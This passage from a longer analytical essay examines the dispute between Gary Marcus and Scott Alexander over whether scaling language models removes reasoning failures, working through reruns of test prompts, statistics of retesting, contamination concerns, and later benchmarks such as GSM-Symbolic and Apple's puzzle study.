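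Hand-written code also still helps. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 routines for common tasks, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster, and let language models choose which to run. Across 14 models, the average BALROG score rose from 0.69 to 1.98 per cent. With the routines, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the fourth level in 84 per cent of its games, compared with 3 per cent when it had to choose every keystroke itself.

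These results support Marcus's recommendation of hybrids more than his claim about a wall. Adding ordinary code made language models much better at NetHack. But the best game on the leaderboard, where models play without tools, also improved enormously within two years. No published run has come close to winning, and the scores can't show how much of the improvement was due to model size.

### The six kinds of problem

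Alexander's retests concerned particular prompts. In his first reply, Marcus conceded that several of his examples no longer worked, but said that they had only ever illustrated more general problems. He and Davis had sorted the failures in their MIT Technology Review article into six kinds:

- biological reasoning
- physical reasoning
- social reasoning
- practical reasoning
- keeping track of objects and individuals
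- non sequiturs

For instance, the fatal grape juice was a biological mistake, and the lawyer's bathing suit was a social one. Marcus asked whether anyone would seriously claim that GPT-3 or any of its successors had solved even one of the six problems.

Davis had just found a new biological mistake by GPT-3. Researchers had recently discovered that GPT-3 did better on some standard tests if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Davis wrote that Sally's cow had died the day before, asked when it would be alive again, and added the phrase. GPT-3's answer was that the burial would take a few hours and a new cow would take nine months to be born, so the dead cow would be alive again in nine months at the earliest. According to Marcus, Davis got this answer on his first attempt.

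Marcus granted that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw "zero qualitative change". The newer models had more data about how people put words together, which is useful for matching patterns, but he saw no reason to think they had acquired a model of the world. A world model is an internal representation of objects, people and causes that a system can use to work out what follows from a situation.

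The distinction between a prompt and a kind of problem is fair, and Alexander had conceded it with ELIZA 2.0. But Marcus's test, whether he and Davis can still find failures, is not very sensitive to improvement. Suppose a model gets one question in five wrong. Someone who asks it ten independent questions has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. If a later model gets only one in 50 wrong, a hundred questions give almost the same chance, 87 per cent. The later model fails a tenth as often, but a tester who keeps asking questions will probably still find failures in both.

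When Marcus offered his wager on GPT-4, he allowed that it might make fewer glaring errors per attempt, and that breaking it might take three paragraphs instead of one. He would still have denied that it had a causal model of the world. His claim is hard to refute by counting correct answers because it is about how the model arrives at them. A low error rate is some evidence that a model represents the world, but he never said how low the rate would have to be.

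### What Marcus meant by a wall

In his second reply, Marcus insisted that the failures were evidence, not proof. But he argued that scaling had already had a good trial, with a larger budget than all but a handful of projects in history, so the failures that remained were a reason to consider alternatives seriously. He added that even Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer with whom he often clashed, thought scale was unlikely to be enough.

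The strength of that trial as evidence depends on how large a network the scaling hypothesis requires. Alexander had estimated that GPT-3 was only a thousandth the size of a brain, so he could accept that it made mistakes without giving up the hypothesis.

Marcus found further support in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The paper on it had 442 authors and appeared a day or two before his reply. The tests covered many abilities, and models improved with size on only some of them. Marcus quoted a phrase from the paper's conclusion, "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone", and wrote that "the stuff that isn't scaling is the 'wall'".

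DeepMind's tests of Gopher, which included 62 BIG-bench tasks, had already shown the same unevenness. On recognising figures of speech, the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 16.8 per cent and Gopher scored 52.7 per cent. On a task about sequences of events in time, Gopher did worse than a smaller model.

But an ability that has stopped improving at one size may start again at another. Rae and colleagues reported these scores on a multiple-choice reading test for high-school students, where guessing would get about 25 per cent:

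| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 417 million | 27.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 26.0% |
| 7.1 billion | 30.6% |
| 280 billion | 71.6% |

The first 17-fold increase in model size added about three percentage points to reading comprehension scores, and the next 39-fold increase added 41. Anyone who had stopped at 7.1 billion parameters could have concluded that larger models would not do much better. Marcus had good evidence, at least for mathematics and logic, that some abilities weren't improving in 2022, but it was much weaker evidence that they never would.

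Marcus's Nautilus essay is more cautious than its title, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which suggests that the whole field was about to stop advancing. He wrote that deep learning "may" already be running into scaling limits and was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns, and his evidence concerned only some measures. In June 2022 he also agreed with Alexander that language models had at least a little room left to improve.

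In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus graded his essay claim by claim. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", including GPT-4, but said the essay had been about the obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not overcome them. He would have changed little apart from updating the examples and "slightly softening the title", to make clear that progress in some directions doesn't mean progress in all of them.

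The wall is therefore best understood as a limit on particular abilities, above all reliable reasoning and comprehension. The title was wrong if read literally, since progress continued, as Marcus acknowledged in 2024. But the claim about particular abilities is serious, and he defended that claim against Alexander.

Marcus's grades are generous, however. He marked nearly every claim "still true", and gave several forecasts the grade "pending/still true", although a pending forecast has not yet come true. He also wrote that scaling had "undeniably helped" but had not solved any of the problems he had raised. By that standard, a model that rarely makes a mistake gets the same mark as one that makes it constantly. He counted retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model with the question, as a symbolic technique of the kind he had urged.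 If he is right, some of the improvement in language models since 2022 supports his programme.

Marcus has said what would change his mind. Scott Aaronson had asked him to name a task on which GPT-10 would still do badly if researchers added no new ideas. Marcus replied that GPT-10 would have to read whole novels and watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' conflicts and motives, and tell people when to laugh. He promised to post a YouTube video admitting he had been wrong if it could do all this and was just like GPT-3 but bigger, with "no extra bells and whistles".

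## Did the failures on Marcus's lists disappear?

By June 2022 some of the failures had disappeared, but fewer than Alexander's results suggested. Most of his fifteen prompts now got sensible answers, but he had chosen only prompts that an older model had got wrong. When Davis and Marcus reran their whole GPT-3 list, they found hardly any improvement. In March 2023 GPT-4 passed all fifteen of Alexander's prompts. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the longer list since.

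### The rerun of June 2022

Davis and Marcus gave text-davinci-002 almost all the prompts they had tried in 2020. They dropped a few duplicates, corrected a misspelling or two, and ran each of the remaining 80 prompts once at temperature 0.7. The experiment tested whether the instruction-tuned version was better than the original GPT-3, which Marcus had doubted in a passage that Alexander quoted in Astral Codex Ten.

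| | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| text-davinci-002, 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

Davis and Marcus acknowledged that the newer model gave fewer bizarre answers, stayed on topic and made subtler mistakes. But they graded strictly, counting an answer as a success only if it had no errors of content and no significant errors of style. One clear mistake made it a failure. They marked an answer as flawed if it was merely far-fetched or badly written.

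Some of the grades are open to dispute. In one story, a diner without a spoon tries to drink cold tomato soup from a napkin. The model's answer was to ask the waiter for a spoon, which was sensible, or for a fork or a straw if there were no spoons. Davis and Marcus failed the answer because of the fork, though they thought the rest was fine. In another story, two friends of the same size admire each other's coats, and the model's answer had one of them buy the other's. Davis and Marcus failed this too, probably because they wanted a swap. They were more generous with an answer that said a teaspoon of lubricant made a glass of cranberry juice extremely sweet, which they passed.

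Changing any one of these grades moves the total by little more than a point. A difference in how the two tests were graded may matter more. In 2020 Marcus and Davis did not penalise GPT-3 for repeating its prompt, since repetition doesn't show a failure of understanding. But in 2022 they marked a correct answer about a theatre seat as flawed, apparently because the model had repeated the whole sentence.

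The newer answers were also often longer, which gave the model more chances to make a mistake. In one story, a woman looking for a dog meets a friend who must give up her dog because someone called Katie is allergic to it. The model correctly had the woman adopt the dog, but then added that the dog and Katie had been best friends ever since. Davis and Marcus failed the answer for that last remark, though it would presumably have passed if the model had stopped one sentence earlier.

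Even with perfect grading, a gain of five points is too small to mean much. If both sets of tests were independent random samples, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, would be

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 157 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 80) ≈ 0.069

or about seven points. A 95 per cent range therefore runs from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about 18. The totals don't establish that the newer model was better, but they don't rule out a sizeable improvement either.

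However, the tests were not random samples. In 2020 Marcus and Davis called the totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged researchers from using the prompts to measure progress, but two years later they used the prompts for roughly that purpose.

### The effect of temperature

The 45 per cent pass rate for 2020 combines results from two temperature settings. GPT-3 passed 48 of 82 tests (59 per cent) at temperature 0 but only 23 of 75 (31 per cent) at 0.7, the only setting used in the 2022 rerun.

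Marcus and Davis published the setting and grade of every test, so anyone can match the two lists prompt by prompt. In the table below, a gain is a prompt that the newer model passed and the older one did not, and a loss is the reverse. A flawed answer does not count as a pass. One pair of prompts differs slightly in wording.

| Older results used for comparison | Prompts | Passed in 2020 | Passed in 2022 | Gains | Losses |
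|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 at temperature 0 | 80 | 48 (60%) | 40 (50%) | 10 | 18 |
| GPT-3 at temperature 0.7 | 74 | 23 (31%) | 37 (50%) | 19 | 5 |

The newer model did much better than the older one at the same temperature, by 19 to 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen less than one time in a hundred. The newer model did somewhat worse, by 10 to 18, against the older model's answers at temperature 0, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance nearly one time in five.

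The comparison at temperature 0.7 is the closer of the two, but it isn't exact because in 2020 Summers-Stay also used settings that excluded the least likely words and discouraged repetition. Davis and Marcus did not run text-davinci-002 at temperature 0, so they could not compare each model at its best.

Much of the gain at 0.7 came from staying on topic. One prompt puts a sack of potatoes on top of the flour needed for baking bread. In 2020 GPT-3's answer correctly moved the potatoes, but then added that someone had stolen the butter. The newer model's answer was just to lift the sack. This is a real improvement, especially for anyone who uses the answers, but it is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because the older model had also solved the potato problem.

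### Frogs, trophies and the Moon

Davis and Marcus also looked for backsliding, where a newer model fails a prompt that an older one passed. In their example, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, and the prompt asks for the number of frogs. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the newer text-davinci-002 answered five.

They argued that nothing in machine learning prevents a new version from failing at things the old version could do, and the general point is sound. Developers release a new version if it does better on average by the measures they care about, and nobody was checking that it could still do everything the old one could.

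But the frog prompt is a poor example of this, because the correct answer came from a single run at temperature 0 and the wrong one from a single run at 0.7. In 2020 Summers-Stay tried 74 of these prompts on GPT-3 at both temperatures, and it passed 32 of them at one temperature but not the other. So even an unchanged model would have produced many reversals like the one with the frogs.

There is better evidence that some failures persisted. In one prompt, a shelf holds 15 trophies, five are sold and a new one is added, which leaves 11. GPT-3 answered 15 in 2020, and the newer model answered 16. Alexander had reported that GPT-3 correctly added one trophy to two, but that success did not extend to this slightly longer sum.

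The most persistent failures were on four prompts about an astronaut who looks towards the Earth from the Moon during an eclipse. GPT-3 failed all four at both temperatures in 2020, and the newer text-davinci-002 also failed all four, for a total of twelve failures in twelve tests. In one prompt, the astronaut is on the near side of the Moon during a lunar eclipse. She should see the Earth blocking the Sun, with a bright ring around it where the atmosphere bends the light. In text-davinci-002's output, she saw the Earth's shadow as a cone about to touch the Moon's surface.

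### Why retesting old failures exaggerates progress

Davis and Marcus accused Alexander of "tipping the scales" by trying only prompts that GPT-3 had failed. This hides any prompts that GPT-3 passed but a newer model fails. It also makes the newer model look better than it is, because some of the original failures were due to chance.

Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each prompt. If a tester picks six prompts that it failed and tries them again, the model will pass three on average. There are 64 equally likely sequences of passes and failures, and 22 contain at least four passes, so the unchanged model has a 34 per cent chance of correcting at least four of its six mistakes.

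The effect is smaller when some prompts are harder than others, because the failures will then include more of the hard ones. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of 50 easy prompts and a 20 per cent chance of passing each of 50 hard ones, it still passes half of them on average. But 40 of its 50 expected failures are on hard prompts. On a second attempt, it passes about eight of those 40 and eight of the ten easy ones it failed, or 16 of the 50. The chance of correcting at least four of six failures falls from 34 per cent to about 9 per cent.

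In general, if the chance of success varies between prompts with mean μ and variance σ², then

P(pass on retest | failed before) = μ − σ² / (1 − μ)

If every prompt is equally hard, the variance is zero, and a prompt the model failed before is as likely to succeed as any other. At the other extreme, the model always passes some prompts and always fails the rest, so every correction reflects a real change rather than luck.

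The 2020 tests roughly show where GPT-3 lay between these extremes. Of the prompts it did not pass at temperature 0, Summers-Stay also tried 29 at 0.7, and GPT-3 passed five of them (17 per cent). Five of Alexander's six GPT-3 prompts were failures at temperature 0. The sixth, about the cigarette, was a failure at 0.7, where more of the failures were bad luck. GPT-3 would probably have passed one or two of the six by chance on another attempt.

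Alexander counted four clear corrections and gave half a mark for another. Davis and Marcus ran their versions of the same six prompts and counted three successes, two failures and one flawed answer. The flawed answer, to the prompt about cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, was that the drink wouldn't taste great. Alexander's model produced an answer that even Davis and Marcus considered clearly correct. Both results are better than luck alone would probably produce, but Davis and Marcus's is less impressive.

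On the strict grading, GPT-3 failed 24 prompts from the full list at both temperatures in 2020, so bad luck is a less likely explanation for those failures. In 2022 text-davinci-002 passed six of the 24. For example, GPT-3 had responded to a prompt about rain-soaked flour with a plan to dry it out, whereas the newer model's response was to buy more. The newer model still failed the other 18.

At least one of the six corrections was probably not luck, because more than one answer supports it. In that story, a boy called Alexander points out a cat to Chloe, who goes to pet it. In 2020, GPT-3 answered that Chloe didn't know he had seen the cat. Davis's *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) mentions about ten further runs of the story that he left out because GPT-3 had answered correctly. He described the collection as somewhat cherry-picked for failure.

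### The prompts that Marcus and Davis left out

The blogger nostalgebraist had pointed out a bias in the opposite direction when the 2020 results appeared. Marcus and Davis had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They threw out every prompt that got a reasonable answer and did not count them. Nostalgebraist observed that there could have been a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure.

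Marcus and Davis had disclosed all this, and they never claimed that their prompts were representative. But it means that neither 45 nor 50 per cent is an estimate of how often GPT-3 got everyday questions right. The true figure was presumably higher for both versions. The screening also shows how much a retest can make a model look better than it is. GPT-3 passed nearly half of its tests on prompts that a closely related model had just failed.

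The effect on the comparison between 2020 and 2022 is harder to judge. The original GPT-3 was probably more like the model inside AI Dungeon than text-davinci-002 was, so screening out prompts the game had answered correctly would have lowered the older model's score more and made the improvement look too large. Screening also removed easy prompts that a newer model might have failed, the same omission that Davis and Marcus later criticised in Alexander's retest.

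nostalgebraist also objected that some of the prompts were surreal and that Marcus and Davis then penalised GPT-3 for answering in kind. In one, a diner tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner borrow a neighbour's spoon, and Marcus and Davis failed it on the grounds that nobody in a restaurant does that. Nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either, and borrowing a spoon seems the more sensible of the two.

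### What Alexander's own marks show

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that each deficiency Marcus found is corrected in the next GPT model, within a year or two. His own marks don't fully support this. He found only nine clear corrections among the fifteen prompts, and the answers to the prompts about the keys, the water bottle and Jack's top were still wrong in 2022.

Only his first round, on the GPT-2 prompts, compared different generations, since the second compared two versions of GPT-3. Some independent evidence supports the first round's result. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-3 handled every example of this kind that the post's author tried. But the author had rephrased the examples as questions for an imaginary Stephen Hawking, described as a very smart man who answers correctly, and GPT-2 had not been given that framing.

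### GPT-4 and the problem of contamination

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the next generation in Alexander's claim. That month another user of the same forum gave it all fifteen prompts from Alexander's post and judged every answer correct, including those about the keys, the bottle and Jack's top.

The test was informal, and one person both ran and graded it. To save time, because GPT-4 was slow, the tester first told it to complete each prompt in 50 words or less and said that shorter answers were better. But the instruction also turned an open-ended story into a task, and it limited the rambling that had made text-davinci-002 fail several prompts. Neither Alexander nor Davis and Marcus had given the earlier models such an instruction.

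Even so, luck is an unlikely explanation for the result. A model with an even chance on each prompt would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of passing all fifteen. But the test can't show that GPT-4 had stopped making such mistakes, since a model that passes 82 per cent of the time would still pass fifteen in a row about one time in twenty.

If the result holds, Alexander was right that these failures would disappear, though some took longer than he had suggested. Marcus published the prompts about the keys and the bottle in January 2020, and GPT-3 still failed them. The failure on the prompt about Jack's top took 31 months to disappear after the prompt appeared in *MIT Technology Review*.

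Other forum members objected that GPT-4 might have learned the answers from the internet. This problem, called contamination, occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or discussion of them. By 2023 Marcus's prompts had been online for about three years, and critics and admirers of GPT had discussed them at length. One member strongly suspected that OpenAI had deliberately included the prompts in GPT-4's training.

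A defender replied that the published copies mostly show the wrong answers, so a model that merely imitated them would repeat the mistakes. This is only partly true, because the MIT Technology Review article explains that the diners should tip the table on its side or take off its legs, and that Jack will make Janet take the top back. A model could have learned the right answers from those explanations.

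The tester then reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. When asked which prompts Marcus had used, it didn't seem to produce any of the real ones. Both results are evidence against simple memorisation, but two reworded prompts is a small sample, and a model can benefit from text it can't recite on request. Alexander's check in 2022 was more thorough because it used an unpublished variant of every prompt.

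Gary Smith, an economist and critic of AI, had already suspected OpenAI of having GPT-3's answers corrected by hand, according to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022). In January 2022 he asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and its answers contradicted each other. In March he asked twice more, and it sensibly answered "no" both times. It also now gave reasonable answers to the prompts about the dining table and the cigarette. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to help train the model, and Smith concluded that they were making the corrections, sometimes overnight.

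OpenAI denied employing anyone to edit the answers, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and it gave an evasive answer one day and a good one the next. A commenter on the post asked GPT-3 the same question several times. Three answers chose the match, and one said that either would do. Ordinary sampling could therefore explain the apparent overnight correction.

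Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the full list of 80 prompts on GPT-4 or any later model. Given GPT-4's fifteen passes, newer models would very likely score far above 50 per cent. But the original wording is now a poor test, because Davis and Marcus put the whole list online in 2022 with a grade beside every answer. A useful rerun would need reworded versions of all 80 prompts and several answers to each.

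## Did new failures of the same kinds take their place?

New failures replaced the old ones, at least until 2025. Testers found them in GPT-4 and in the first reasoning models, and many concerned physical and spatial reasoning, as before. But the questions that exposed them were mostly longer or harder than Marcus's old prompts. When testers gave successive models the same questions, the later models usually made fewer mistakes.

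### The bet on GPT-4

In June 2022, Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4's physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model had basically the same architecture as GPT-3, with more data. He said that his goalposts had not moved, because they were all in *Rebooting AI*, which went to press before he and Davis had heard of GPT-2.

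Scott Alexander declined the offer because he expected to lose. He treated it as a bet on whether GPT-4 would be perfect, and he had never claimed it would be. Since both men expected the same result, the bet could not have shown which of them was right about scaling.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked the second condition, because OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its architecture when it released the model in March 2023.

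A day is also long enough to find failures in a model that rarely fails. Two people who together ask one question every two minutes for ten hours will ask 300. If the model gets only one question in a hundred wrong, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

| Error rate | Questions needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Failures expected in 300 questions |
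|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 60 |
| 5% | 59 | 15 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.3 |

The number of failures is much more informative than the fact that there were some. Marcus bet on finding "lots" but gave no figure. He and Davis also don't pick questions at random. They have years of practice at guessing what a model will get wrong, so they would probably find more failures in a day than the table suggests.

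A better test would stick to one kind of question, write new examples for each new model, and record every attempt, including successes. The error rate should level off well above zero if Marcus is right about that kind of question, and keep falling if Alexander is right. The testers should also give people the same questions, because otherwise nobody knows how low an error rate to require of the models. The tests that researchers have run since 2022 each meet some of these requirements.

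### Marcus on GPT-4 and the word "third"

In an essay published soon after GPT-4's release and republished by Communications of the ACM, Marcus called the model both amazing and a failure. It did astonishingly well on standardised exams, and companies had already built it into their products. But he thought it was only quantitatively better than its predecessors, and that OpenAI's own account of its limits read like a repeat of his earlier essay on deep learning hitting a wall.

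Marcus's main complaint was about truthfulness. He reported that Microsoft's search engine Bing, which used GPT-4 together with current search results, still invented facts, which researchers call hallucination. This is a serious fault in a search engine, but Alexander's prompts had hardly tested for it, so the two men were partly talking about different things.

Marcus also complained that even after billions of training examples, GPT-4 couldn't understand the word "third" in questions about the third word of a sentence or the third letter of a word. When an online forum user tried some questions like these, GPT-4 correctly picked the third item in a list and the third word of a short sentence. It failed when asked for the third letter of the third word of the question itself, which began "What is the third letter". GPT-4 took "third" to be the third word, but the third word is "the". One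 reader admitted missing the mistake.

Forum members mostly blamed tokenization, which cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. The model receives a code for each piece rather than its letters, so it has to learn spelling indirectly. This explains mistakes about letters better than mistakes about words, because spaces mark most word boundaries. One member suggested that people rarely write about the position of words in a sentence, so the model had few examples to learn from. Another reported that GPT-4 could give the third digit of the third three-digit prime, which suggests that it had no general trouble with "third".

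These mistakes are poor evidence for the wall thesis. Someone who received every word as a code number would have trouble with spelling too, however well they understood the world. The mistakes also fall outside the six kinds of problem that Marcus and Davis listed.

### Davis and Aaronson's 105 problems

Davis produced better evidence with Scott Aaronson, who had been more impressed by GPT-3 than Davis was and was then on leave at OpenAI. In the summer of 2023, they tested GPT-4 on 105 original maths and science problems for *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023). They wrote the problems and answers before they began testing, so the set didn't have the bias of the GPT-3 list, from which Marcus and Davis had removed the prompts that a related model handled well.

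Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 with two aids. One let it send calculations to Wolfram Alpha, an online service for mathematics and facts, and the other let it write and run programs in Python. With either aid, it correctly worked out the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible in binary arithmetic, which is about 0.289. But with either aid, it wrongly answered that two people could not each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other, even though the lake is about 300 miles long.

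GPT-4 often used the aids badly. It queried Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War without success, then gave up, although it can give the date without help. But one of its solutions was more elegant than Davis's own, and another included a consideration he had overlooked. Davis and Aaronson rated its overall performance at the level of a middling undergraduate, though no undergraduate would have had the same strengths and weaknesses. They warned that the set was too small and haphazard for statistical conclusions.

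In September 2024 Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found a large improvement (Davis 2024, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*).

| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, 2023 | GPT-4 with Python, 2023 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical, by Davis | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 without calculation, by Davis | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
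| 20 numerical, by Aaronson | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |
| All 105 | 53.3 | 58.0 | 90 |

Guessing would have earned 22.6 points on the 53 questions without calculation, so GPT-4's scores on those are less impressive than they look. Davis's total for o1-preview may be slightly too high, because he describes mistakes on two numerical problems that he doesn't list as wrong. Even with a score of 88, o1-preview lost only 17 points, compared with 47 for the better version of GPT-4. Davis compared o1-preview to a strong maths or physics student with Wikipedia and a calculator. The problems and answers had been online for a year, but he doubted that this had made much difference.

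Most of the remaining mistakes involved spatial reasoning. In a problem about a satellite's path over the Earth, o1-preview ignored the Earth's rotation despite an instruction not to. In another, it treated two positively charged nuclei as attracting each other rather than repelling.

The eclipse questions come closest to a continuous record of one kind of failure. GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 failed all four prompts about an astronaut watching an eclipse from the Moon. For the 2023 tests, Davis wrote eight multiple-choice questions on the subject, each with eight possible answers. GPT-4 got two right with Wolfram Alpha and three with Python. Random guessing would get one right on average. According to Davis, o1-preview correctly answered all four questions about an astronaut on the near side of the Moon, but then gave the same four answers for an astronaut on the far side, who can't see the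 Earth.

The models improved, but after four years they still got half of these questions wrong. Davis and Aaronson thought anyone with an elementary-school grasp of eclipses could answer them. The format had also become easier, because the newer questions offered answers to choose from and the GPT-3 prompts had not.

Twelve other questions each named three cities in the Americas and asked whether they ran clockwise or anticlockwise on a map. GPT-4 had done little better than chance on these. The newer model looked up each city's latitude and longitude and applied a formula for the area of a polygon, whose sign gives the direction. Davis ran only three of the twelve and gave the model credit for the rest because the method would work on all of them. He suggested questions where the method would fail, such as a trip from San Francisco to Tokyo to Perth and back, which crosses the edge of an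 ordinary map. He also proposed asking which way the pen turns at the end of the digit 6. He didn't run either question, but they show how to write new questions of the same kind that a memorised method won't solve.

### GSM-Symbolic and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) tried to do this on a larger scale. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made some problems longer by adding clauses. In a further set, called GSM-NoOp, they added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

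In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average, but their size doesn't affect the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and a small model from Meta both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
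|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning. They pointed out that most models did worse on the new versions than on the original 100 problems, and that scores varied from one set of versions to the next. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, which scored 95.0 on the originals. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that the drops were not statistically significant for other models either. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that this would follow from their critics' assumptions.

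The variation between sets is also smaller than it sounds. Gemma2-9b averaged 79.1 per cent, and its scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of about three points. If it had answered each of the 100 questions in a set correctly with probability 0.791, independently of the others, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 4.1

points. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a model that understood a problem would not have a probability of solving it. If it could solve the problem once, it would solve it again with different names. This is a demanding standard, but a fair one for a system that is supposed to apply a rule, and Marcus's example of adding two to any number relies on the same idea.

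The results for irrelevant remarks are stronger. GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points, about six standard errors even if the 50 versions of each problem count as only one observation. But some of the remarks are easy to misread. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The loaves cost $60 more, but o1-preview compared only the food kept and answered $39. Some pupils might do the same, because they learn to expect every number in a school problem to matter. Without scores from people on the same problems, it is hard to tell how much of the fall reflects bad reasoning.

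Another of o1-preview's mistakes is harder to excuse. The problem gave the current prices of some school supplies, mentioned that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now, and the model took 10 per cent off the bill.

OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1-preview four months apart. The error rate on grade-school problems containing an irrelevant remark fell from 37 per cent for GPT-4o to 23 per cent for o1-preview. This is a large improvement for such a short time, but o1-preview still failed more than one in five of these problems.

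### Apple's puzzles

Several of the same researchers then tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

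They mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, and a program checked every move. The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

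Two other results were more surprising. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model collapsed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of room for more. And when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, the model still collapsed at about the same point. They took this as a reason to study how well such models manipulate symbols, and cited Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind*.

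Critics found a plain error in the design. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that one of the other puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had given the models these unsolvable versions and marked them wrong for not solving them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same objection. Other critics complained that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions might not fit within the limit on a model's output.

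In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They argued that their main findings still held, because the models mostly failed River Crossing even with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before length could be a problem. These are good answers to both objections.

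Still, the collapse may be less sudden than it looks. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* calculates that a model that gets each piece of text right with probability 0.9999 has just under a 37 per cent chance of writing 10,000 pieces without a mistake. The same calculation for the moves in the Tower of Hanoi gives the following chances of a perfect solution.

| Disks | Moves | If each move is 99% reliable | If each move is 99.9% reliable |
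|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

A model whose reliability per move never changed would therefore appear to collapse between five and ten disks. Because the solutions get longer so quickly as disks are added, a model that made a tenth as many mistakes per move would collapse only about three disks later, so the test makes a big improvement look small.

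But constant reliability can't explain all the results. Claude solved the puzzle with five disks almost every time. If it had made a mistake about once in every 40 moves, as the first errors with eight disks suggest, it would have solved the smaller puzzle less than half the time. So it must have become less reliable on each move as the puzzle grew. In River Crossing it went wrong after about four moves, and Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains few worked examples of that puzzle. A model that does well on familiar puzzles and badly on short, unfamiliar ones is relying on something other than a general rule. This is the strongest support for Marcus in the tests of reasoning models, though few people could give the 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle from memory without a mistake.

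Shojaee and colleagues didn't let the models write programs, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi is well known and would have revealed little about their reasoning. This is reasonable for a study of reasoning, but it means the results are little evidence of what the models can do with ordinary software.

The problem persisted for at least another generation. *seqBench* (2025) tests how long a chain of reasoning steps a model can follow, using problems of adjustable difficulty. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *seqBench* added a figure to its appendix and reported that GPT-5 failed in the same pattern as the earlier models. *seqBench* is a different test from Apple's, and it came out a year before GPT-6 Astra.

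### The dispute over goalposts

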